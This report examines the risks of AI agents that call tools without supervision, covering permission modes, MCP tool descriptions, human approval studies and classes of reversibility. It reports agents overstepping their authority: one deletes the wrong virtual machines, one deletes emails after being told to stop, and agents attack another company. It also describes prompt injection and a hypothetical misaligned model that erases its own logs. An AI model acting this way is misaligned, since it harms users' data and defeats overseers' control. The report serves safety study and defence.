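# Safety risks of AI agents that call tools unattended

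## How an agent calls tools and what makes a run unattended

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps. It acts on other software by calling tools, such as functions that list files, send messages or change database records. An agent runs unattended when it does this in the background, often overnight, without anyone checking each action. Language models make mistakes, and outsiders can mislead them. A person reviewing each step might catch a mistake before it takes effect, but an unattended agent can delete a file or send an email before anyone knows something is wrong.

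Light supervision is part of what people mean by an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, grades systems by how well they pursue complex goals "with limited direct supervision". Its example of the danger is an imaginary assistant whose user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

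### The tool-call loop

Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent has three tools: `list_files`, `move_file` and `delete_file`. The steps below follow Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which covers Claude models.

1. The client, meaning the program that runs the agent, sends the model the user's request together with a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names `list_files` and gives the folder's path as its argument. Nothing has touched the folder yet.
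3. The client decides whether the call goes ahead. If it does, ordinary software outside the model carries it out and produces a list of file names.
4. The client adds that list to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model finds `budget (1).xlsx` next to `budget.xlsx`, takes the first for a duplicate, and requests `delete_file` with its path. The cycle goes back to step 3 and repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

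OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange for the company's models, with the application again executing the code. Because the model never runs anything itself, the user's side can still stop the deletion at step 3, no matter how confident the model is that the file is a duplicate.

The model never receives the tool's code, only a description before the call and a result after it. It can learn whether `delete_file` moves a file to a recycle bin or destroys it only if the description or the result includes that information.

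Some tools skip step 3. For web search, code execution and a few others, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and several calls may finish before any response reaches the user's application. The application cannot block calls that have already run, so the user controls these tools by choosing beforehand whether to enable them.

### Clients, servers and the tool description

If a storage company hosts the folder, it may offer the three folder tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that provides and describes tools. It can run on the user's machine or at the storage company.

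Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the user's side into a host application, which enforces consent and security policy, and the clients it creates, one for each server it talks to. The protocol's maintainers also use the term more loosely when they write of "the client" asking for confirmation. This looser sense is more convenient, with "the client" meaning whatever runs the agent and decides whether calls go ahead.

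The client sends each server a `tools/list` message to request its tools, combines the lists into one for the model, and forwards the model's choices with `tools/call`. According to the maintainers' post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the current revision also includes the tool's name in a header of the web request, so a company can place a checkpoint between client and server that authorises calls without parsing their contents.

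By design, servers receive only the context they need, not the whole conversation. The storage server in the example receives a path and a request to delete, but not the instruction to "tidy the folder", so it cannot check whether the deletion fits the task. The model has the task but not the tool's code, so it relies on the server's description of what the tool does. The client sits between them and has access to both the task and the call, but it relies on the server's description too.

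That account is the tool description. The Model Context Protocol specification lists its parts, which for `delete_file` might look like this:

| Part | Example | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `delete_file` | The model, to choose the tool; the client, to route the call |
| Title and icons (optional) | "Delete a file" | A person, on the client's screen |
| Description text | "Deletes the file at the given path" | The model |
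| Input schema | One required argument, `path`, as text | The model, to fill in; software, to check the arguments |
| Output schema (optional) | A yes/no field, `deleted` | The client, to check the result |
| Annotations (optional) | Destructive: yes | The client's program |

The last column describes usual practice, as MCP does not specify how an application uses its model or what information it gives the model. Usually, the model chooses a tool largely from free text, while the client can use the annotations, which are yes/no hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", to decide whether to interrupt the user. The server's author writes both the text and the annotations, and the format does not ensure that they agree.

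### From approving every call to approving none

The Model Context Protocol specification states that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, while a requirement would use "MUST". The protocol also does not prescribe how to involve the user. How much a person gets to approve therefore depends on the client and its settings.

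Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings that cover the whole range. Manual mode is at the strict end, and Anthropic says the program then stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. It asks through a permission prompt, which covers a single call. In this mode the user would see the request to delete `budget (1).xlsx` and could refuse it.

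The next step is approval by rule. A mode named `acceptEdits` lets the agent edit files and run common file commands, including `rm`, which deletes files, inside its working directory without a prompt. An agent working directly in the shared folder could therefore delete the supposed duplicate without asking. Users can also add rules that pre-approve or block particular tools. Such rules check a call's tool, command and path, which can look the same whether the call deletes a duplicate or the only good copy of a budget.

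In auto mode, a second model reviews tool calls in the user's place. Anthropic has made this the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The least restrictive mode, `bypassPermissions`, skips nearly all permission prompts, but rules that forbid a tool outright still apply.

All of these settings act on the client. Anthropic tells users that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. Writing "never delete anything" into the task makes a deletion less likely, but it does not withdraw permission for one.

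### What makes a run unattended

In an unattended run, nobody reviews each call before it executes, and nobody is present to interrupt. Shavit and colleagues likewise treated approval and interruptibility as separate practices. Approval can stop a single call before it has any effect, while interruption can stop a series of calls even after the first bad one has gone through. For example, a user who leaves auto mode on and watches the terminal approves nothing, but can still halt the agent after it has deleted three of two hundred files.

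A run can be unattended even when the user is at the desk. The user may be reading email in another window, and because auto mode also discourages the agent from stopping to ask clarifying questions, an hour can pass with no reason to look up. A run is also effectively unattended if the user approves permission prompts by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and describes people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because a careful reviewer would also accept most calls if most were harmless.

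An agent can run in a strict permission mode with nobody present to approve its calls, and what happens then depends on how it was started. When a developer starts Claude Code from a script without setting a mode, recent versions begin in Manual mode, and the program denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another mechanism set up beforehand grants it. In a cloud session, the prompt may instead wait until somebody opens the session and answers.

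Servers can run into the same difficulty. Under the current revision of MCP, a tool may pause mid-call to request confirmation from the user, for instance before running a query that would delete data. In the folder example, this gives the user a second chance to save the budget, but only if someone is there to respond.

### The kinds in use in late 2026

Scheduled jobs are the clearest example of an unattended run. Anthropic offers cloud scheduled tasks, which it used to call routines. Each task stores a prompt, usually with a set of code repositories and connectors (links to outside services through MCP). It runs hourly, nightly or weekly on Anthropic's infrastructure, even when the user's laptop is closed. One of Anthropic's sample uses is a weeknight job that labels new issues in a tracker, assigns owners and posts a summary to the team's chat. A new task includes all of the user's connectors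 unless the user removes some. It can write through them as well as read, and its actions there appear under the user's name.

Anthropic has tightened the approval rules for routines. An earlier edition of its documentation, *Automate work with routines*, described runs with no approval prompts. New cloud sessions now start in auto mode where that is available, and some calls still pause the run until a person responds. The agent treats the saved prompt as its assignment, but Anthropic does not count that prompt as approval for a specific later action, such as a deletion.

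Other agents start in response to an event. A scheduled task can respond to a GitHub event, such as a new pull request (a proposed change to a code repository), or to a web request from a monitoring system that has detected errors. People other than the owner may therefore influence the run. On a public repository, a stranger can open a pull request and, unless the owner's filters exclude it, both start the agent and supply part of what it reads. Anthropic guards against one version of this by labelling any text that arrives with a web request as untrusted data, because anyone with the access token can send it.

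OpenAI's equivalent for businesses, workspace agents, combines both kinds of trigger. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that keep working while the user is away, either on a schedule or in response to requests in Slack, the workplace chat service. *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* also lists a trigger through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's *Workspace agents* advertises approval gates for sensitive actions, such as sending messages and updating records. A weeknight job like the one described above consists largely of such actions, so a customer who required approval for all of them would need a person there every night.

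The third kind is the long background session. Claude Code has a command, `/loop`, which repeats a prompt at intervals inside an open session. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* suggests using it to watch a software deployment or check on a long build. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils Workspace Agents, a successor to custom GPTs for enterprises* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can schedule its own future work and resume it over days or weeks. Sessions like these often begin with the user watching and become unattended when the user goes to lunch or to bed, without any change in their settings.

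### Four causes of a dangerous call

An agent with a reasonable task and working tools can still request something harmful. Anthropic distinguishes four causes, shown here with the shared folder:

- Overeager initiative: the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Told to tidy up, it also deletes a colleague's video archive because it takes up space.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches. It deletes a subfolder that it takes for its own scratch copy, and the whole team was using it.
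- Prompt injection: someone has planted instructions in content the agent reads, and they turn it away from the user's task. A document in the folder contains a line telling the agent to send the other files to an outside address, and it does.
- A misaligned model: the model pursues a goal of its own. It deletes the record of its earlier calls so that nobody will restrict it.

In Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. The first could equally be called an honest mistake, and the two categories probably overlap in general, since an agent that oversteps has usually also misjudged what the user wanted. Anthropic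 does not give the number of incidents, so readers cannot tell from the log how common each cause is.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer in auto mode, Anthropic wrote about the fourth cause that it did not currently see this kind of misaligned behaviour in practice. The default reviewer is now Claude Sonnet 5, and the remark is not evidence about the models people run today.

All four causes can produce the same request, `delete_file` with a path. Anthropic concludes that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. That seems right for the single call, but the cause matters for the rest of the run, because later calls may be sound after an honest mistake but are all suspect after a prompt injection.

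A dishonest server is harder to place among the four. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol acknowledge that such a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. From the agent's side, this resembles an honest mistake about what the call would do, but the agent followed the only description it was given.

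## What a person at the screen does that an unattended run lacks

A person watching an agent work can refuse a dangerous call at the permission prompt, tell the agent a fact it lacks, stop the run, or notice the damage soon enough to limit it. An unattended run lacks these safeguards, but how much protection is lost depends on how well the person would have intervened. For example, if a user would have approved the deletion of `budget (1).xlsx` anyway, their absence does not make the outcome worse.

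### How often agents exceed what the user authorised

A person watching an agent is useful only if the agent sometimes does things worth stopping. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents act outside the task a user has given them in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases of overstepping from sources such as online forums, news reports and research papers, and expanded them into 286 tasks for a test environment. In one task, the user asks the agent to work out why some code won't compile and to consult a programming forum. The agent is supposed to read the forum, but posting there from the user's account would go beyond the assignment. The environment never blocks the unauthorised action, and the agent can always finish the job without it.

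Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models and three clients. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's client to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in the same client. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was nearly the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task, so a user who checks only that the work got done would miss the unauthorised actions in those runs.

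In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under prompt injection (17.6%). Ordinary pressures are presumably also far more common than attacks, so most of the oversteps a person at the screen has to catch probably come from overeagerness.

The one-in-five rate does not predict how often an agent would overstep during a night's work. The researchers built their tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, which pushes the rate up. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, and they gave each run five minutes, while a longer run has more chances to go wrong. Many oversteps would also do little damage. In 36.6% of the tasks, the unauthorised action caused no direct safety or privacy harm.

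OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test built from the opening parts of coding sessions inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 each continued the sessions with simulated tools, and a monitor graded the results. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI attributes this partly to Sol treating an action as allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. The company calls the absolute rates low and warns that its internal traffic differs from customer use.

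In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol looked for the names in one place, failed to find them, and picked three other machines without asking. It killed the processes running there and force-removed working copies of code. It acknowledged only later that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost.

Customers have made similar complaints. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said the agent had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Shumer acknowledged that he had been using full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the computer. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, particularly over long runs.

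### Approving calls

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment on how well people catch dangerous calls at the permission prompt. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command caused no harm.

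The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, the second model that reviews calls in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier let through | Total |
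|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were less likely to refuse commands that the classifier missed (5%) than commands that it blocked (15%).

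Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline may have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones. Anthropic does not describe how it chose when to plant each command.

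Real users are probably not quite this bad. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and someone working on their own company's database has more reason to read the commands. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in an announcement meant to persuade customers to use it. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. Still, these objections are unlikely to explain all of a gap as wide as 800 to 6.

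Records of ordinary use support this. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but the contrast does suggest that people push back when they can easily judge what they are shown. A plan comes up occasionally and describes what the agent intends to do. Permission prompts can come up dozens of times a day, often as shell commands, and the right answer is nearly always yes. This is encouraging for unattended runs, because a user can review a plan before leaving the agent to work.

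Many people at the screen have turned off most of their permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

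None of this measures a person who reads every call. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners watched their agents depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. An average over all prompts hides that variation. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it conceded that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

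### Supplying missing facts

In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told an agent "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job whose name matched most closely, and tried to delete it. That job may not have been the one the user meant, and it could have belonged to someone else. A person at the screen could have named the right job in a few seconds.

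Auto mode is meant to block this call because the user never specified the target. Blocking protects the other person's job, but the one the user wanted to cancel keeps running. The classifier has no more information than the agent about which job the user meant. Similarly, the agent that deleted remote branches had been asked to "clean up old branches", and the user may have meant only the local ones. Both agents needed to know what the user meant more than they needed better judgement.

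People often supply such facts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a sample of 500,000 interruptions from Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Claude sorted the interruptions into categories, and the figure does not measure how often people were right.

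Agents also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of the times it stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to request missing credentials or access. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer, so the agent has to wait, give up or guess.

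Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. This does not prove that consulting the user caused the difference, because agents may ask more readily on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. After the researchers adjusted for model, client, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when agents consulted the user.

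The user in these tests was a simulation that responded whenever an agent contacted it and refused any unauthorised proposal. Real users reply late, change their minds or misunderstand the question, so they would probably help less. An agent that often asks the user loses more when nobody answers, and models differ greatly in how often they ask. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%.

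A user can write some of the facts into the task beforehand, but an agent does not always use a fact it has read. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens. When the agents reached the point of confirming an action, they were asked whether anything should stop it. If the relevant fact about the person concerned was on the record in front of them, they answered that they should stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks. If they had read it in an email several screens earlier, they did so in only 2–14%. A person who is present can repeat the fact just before the call, when a note in the opening prompt may be hours old.

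### Interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer calls one by one and interrupt more. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

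Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that these users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The interruption rate is also a poor measure of how many dangers people averted. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

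People also show these habits mostly during short stretches of work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes in early January 2026. A person can watch most of a 45-second turn, but few people would watch an agent for eight hours, even if they were in the room.

Interrupting an agent also requires a working way to stop it. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been testing an open-source agent called OpenClaw on her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she came to trust the agent after it handled a test inbox well for weeks. In February 2026, she connected it to her real inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her instruction to suggest what it would archive or delete but "don't action until I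 tell you to".

The real inbox was much bigger, and working through it apparently filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When this happens to long-running agents, the software compresses the earlier conversation, a process called compaction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives Yue's explanation that the instruction to seek approval was lost at this point. The agent started deleting emails and carried on even though she repeatedly told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

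Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, in an AI-written summary, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That seems to contradict the compaction explanation, but a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence, and her question had just put the instruction back into its context.

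Yue was following the run as it went wrong, but at first she could not stop it. The rule to wait and the order to stop were both messages to the model, and it acted on neither. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model following an instruction. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that oversight requires, among other things, the ability to stop the agent, and that a person who arrives after the consequential change is not a meaningful control. By that standard, a user who can only send the agent chat messages from a phone may provide no more oversight than one who is not watching.

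In the case of the three virtual machines at OpenAI, the agent stopped when the user objected, but it had already killed the processes and removed the working copies, so the objection could only prevent further damage. With many agents, the delay can last days. According to reports that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR published in August 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over about three days in July, and OpenAI moved to contain them only about a week later.

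### Noticing damage early

People are much more likely to notice a mistake when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 participants to complete six Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that failed automatic checks in two, and made an error that passed the checks in two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

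Participants readily recognised the failures that the checks exposed, but they fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents did not. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors, and the six beginners fixed 17%.

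Deleting a file differs from writing wrong code, but both mistakes can be hard to notice. If an agent deletes the only good copy of a budget, the tool returns a success message and the folder looks tidier than before, so the user sees no reason to check again. A deletion that breaks a running website is obvious immediately.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found a silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. When they found the error, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which fits with reading and thinking. Someone can do this checking just as well the next morning as during the run, and perhaps better if the agent is no longer waiting for the next prompt.

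Alertness seems to fade quickly, too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the pattern holds, a visible failure early in a session will not keep a user watchful for the rest of it.

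A person at the desk also may not be watching the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they gave the agent a prompt, did something else and came back only to inspect the result. Another said they scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

Software can detect a visible failure and raise an alarm during an unattended run, but nobody is there to respond, so the agent may go on building on its mistake. For example, it might delete the correct budget at one in the morning, then email the finance team a summary based on the old copy at two. At eight the user may still be able to recover the file, but the team will have had the wrong figures for six hours.

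### Which losses are real

The loss of human approval is the easiest loss to overstate. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment are typical, a user who clicks through prompts stops about one dangerous command in seven, and a classifier can stop more. But this helps only if a classifier or some other check replaces the user, and a run in `bypassPermissions` mode loses even the one in seven. The loss could be serious if the user would have read every call the agent made to a production database, and neither the testers' results nor the 97% approval rate shows how large it would be.

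Much of a person's useful work happens when the agent isn't running. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the results afterwards. Only real-time monitoring requires someone to be present during the run. Before leaving, a user can specify which job to cancel, reject a bad plan, and remove tools the agent doesn't need.

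A user cannot answer an unforeseen question in advance. When Sol failed to find the three virtual machines, only the user could say whether to look elsewhere or drop the task. With no one there to ask, the safe course was to leave every machine alone, but Sol did not do so. An unattended run also loses the user's ability to stop it halfway, which matters if the user would have been watching and had a stop that worked. A user who was reading email in another window, with only a chat message to stop the agent, would have had little ability to stop it anyway.

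The harm from a late answer or a late stop depends on whether anyone can undo the call. Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through its programming interface, and about 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread evenly, a run of 200 calls would contain one or two, but they probably cluster. Nearly half of all the calls were in software engineering, where version control often keeps earlier copies. An agent that answers customers' emails, by contrast, may make an irreversible call every few minutes throughout the night.

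## Which actions can be undone, and by whom

In automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. This definition fits simple cases such as moving a file. It is less useful for an agent with real tools, because it leaves out whether anyone kept the old contents of a file, who has permission to restore them, and whether someone has already seen the change.

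### The planning definition

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, write the definition in STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. A state *s* is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. Taking the action produces the new state

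a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action *a* in a state *s* removes some facts from *s* and adds others, giving *a*[*s*]. The action is reversible in *s* if some sequence of actions π leads back to *s*, so that π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

Whether a tool call can be undone can depend on the state of the system before the call. Suppose an agent moves `budget.xlsx` from the shared folder to an archive. Moving the file back restores the original state, unless the archive already held an older `budget.xlsx` and the move overwrote it. In that case, moving the new file back does not restore the older one.

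Faber and colleagues define reversibility relative to a set of states, S. They call an action uniformly S-reversible if one fixed sequence undoes it from every state in S where the action is possible. Moving a file meets this definition if S contains only states in which the destination has no file of that name. When S is the set of all states, checking whether an action meets the definition is NP-complete even if the undo sequence has to be reasonably short, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

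Whether an action can be undone can depend on the state the system starts in. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 operations that administrators use to manage servers and disks on Amazon's cloud. An earlier checker had wrongly reported that administrators could not undo some of them, such as starting a server, because its model of the service lacked unstated preconditions, for example that a stopped server has no IP address. With these added, it correctly found that administrators could undo every operation but one. It is more dangerous to report wrongly that an action can be undone. Daum and colleagues note that many cloud operations involve restarting a server, which may overwrite settings that nobody can restore through the service's interface.

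Even with the right starting state, the definition only requires that an undo sequence exists. If an agent deletes the only good copy of a budget, making a new file and typing in the old figures would undo the deletion, but nobody can do that without knowing the figures. Faber and colleagues' uniform version excludes this case, since no fixed sequence could recreate every possible budget. Daum and colleagues look for a separate undo plan for each possible old value of whatever the action overwrote. Someone would need a record of the old value to know which plan to use.

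A planning problem usually lists the available actions but not who may take them, and its facts rarely include what people know. If an agent sends an email and then deletes it from both mailboxes, the mailboxes are as they were before, but the recipient may have read the message.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions that cover these gaps. They apply to a principal, the person or account whose existing authority the undo would rely on. The principal can restore the earlier state exactly only if all of them hold:

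1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history that the principal can reach or in a capture, a copy saved before the call.
2. The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. A storage service may keep deleted files for a month but let only administrators restore them. An agent running under an administrator's account could then undo a deletion that an agent running under an intern's account could not, although both made the same call. An agent might also make a budget file public for ten minutes by mistake. The owner knows the old sharing setting and can restore it, but someone may have already downloaded the file, and the owner may have no way to find out.

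Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. If the storage service empties its recycle bin after 30 days, a user can restore a deleted file the morning after the run, but not if nobody notices the deletion until the end of the quarter.

### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes by what it would take to recover from them, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each class. The examples below apply their criteria to the shared folder and a few other common tools.

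| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes no outside state | Act without asking | Listing the files in a folder |
| R1, restorable | The principal writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee |
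| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time | Giving a contractor access to the folder |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or makes up for the effect | Never act autonomously | Emailing a customer |

The worst effect of a call determines its class, and a call that the classifier does not recognise counts as R4. A person can still authorise an R4 call explicitly. If nobody is available overnight, the suggested policies allow an agent only R0 and R1 calls, plus any R2 calls that fit its budget. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested is less specific, and by default asks for approval of any call at R2 or above and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the client's existing rules.

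A file edit can fall at either end of the scale. In the researchers' file experiments, an edit counted as R1 if the client had confirmed that a copy of the file was saved, and as R4 if saving the copy failed, because the edit would then overwrite the only copy. Restoring a saved copy does not undo the edit's other effects. If a website automatically publishes the file whenever it changes, people may read the edited version before the file is restored.

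Refunds are harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi say only that the ability to issue a refund does not prove that the consequences of a payment are bounded. If an agent charges a customer twice, a refund may be adequate compensation, which would make the charge R2. But if the second charge caused the customer to miss a rent payment, a refund doesn't cover the loss. An agent may also issue a refund by mistake. The company then has to recover money from a customer who may not want to return it, which looks more like R3.

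Access changes are R3 even when the principal could reverse them with one click. This seems reasonable, because the danger comes from what people do while they have access. If the contractor reads confidential files before the owner revokes access to the folder, the result is a disclosure, which is R4.

Waghmare and Sufi classify a sent email as R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. When a service automatically notifies people of a change, however, they classify the call by whether the principal can restore what was changed. This can underestimate the consequences. If an agent moves a meeting by mistake, it can restore the calendar entry, but a notified guest may already have changed a train ticket. The researchers acknowledge that the line between disclosure and notification needs clearer guidance.

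The classes also do not measure how bad a mistake would be. Thanking the wrong colleague by email is R4 but nearly harmless, while a large purchase with a 10% cancellation fee could be R2 but very expensive to cancel. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present the classes as an addition to limits on severity and permission.

They have also published draft labels for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. The labels put 333 tools (62%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21%) in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore R4. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible, because that estimate counts calls, not tools. An agent may have a tool for sending email and use it once in a night of reading files. The two teams also used different criteria, so their figures are not directly comparable.

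### Whether better planning helps

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes to study what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions.
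- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much.

The formal condition for the idempotent class is that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. This is the usual meaning of "idempotent", but it is too weak for this purpose. Deleting a file meets the condition, yet the file is still gone. The verbal definition is therefore the better one to use when applying these classes.

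The four classes have no equivalent of R3, and the definition of a reversible action does not specify who has the authority to undo it. An action that only an administrator can undo would count as reversible, even for an agent that has no administrator's account and so could not undo it.

Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate software through its screens, likewise counts a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. A correction works well if the agent gave the wrong time for a meeting next week, but does nothing if it sent a list of salaries to a customer. In an unattended run, even the wrong meeting time may go uncorrected until after people have acted on it, so R4 is the safer default for email. *Task-State Governance* also proposes that an undo screen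 should mark which effects it cannot reverse, so that users don't believe a rollback has fixed everything.

The main claim in *Revisable by Design* is that an agent can be only as flexible as its actions are reversible. Suppose the agent has already taken an action that conflicts with the user's new instructions. If the action is idempotent, there is nothing to undo. If it is reversible, the agent can perform the inverse action, usually with little effort. If it is compensable, the agent must take another action to make up for it, and if it is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better planner or a more capable model cannot reduce the losses in the last two cases, and that the only way to reduce them is to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function or postponing irreversible steps.

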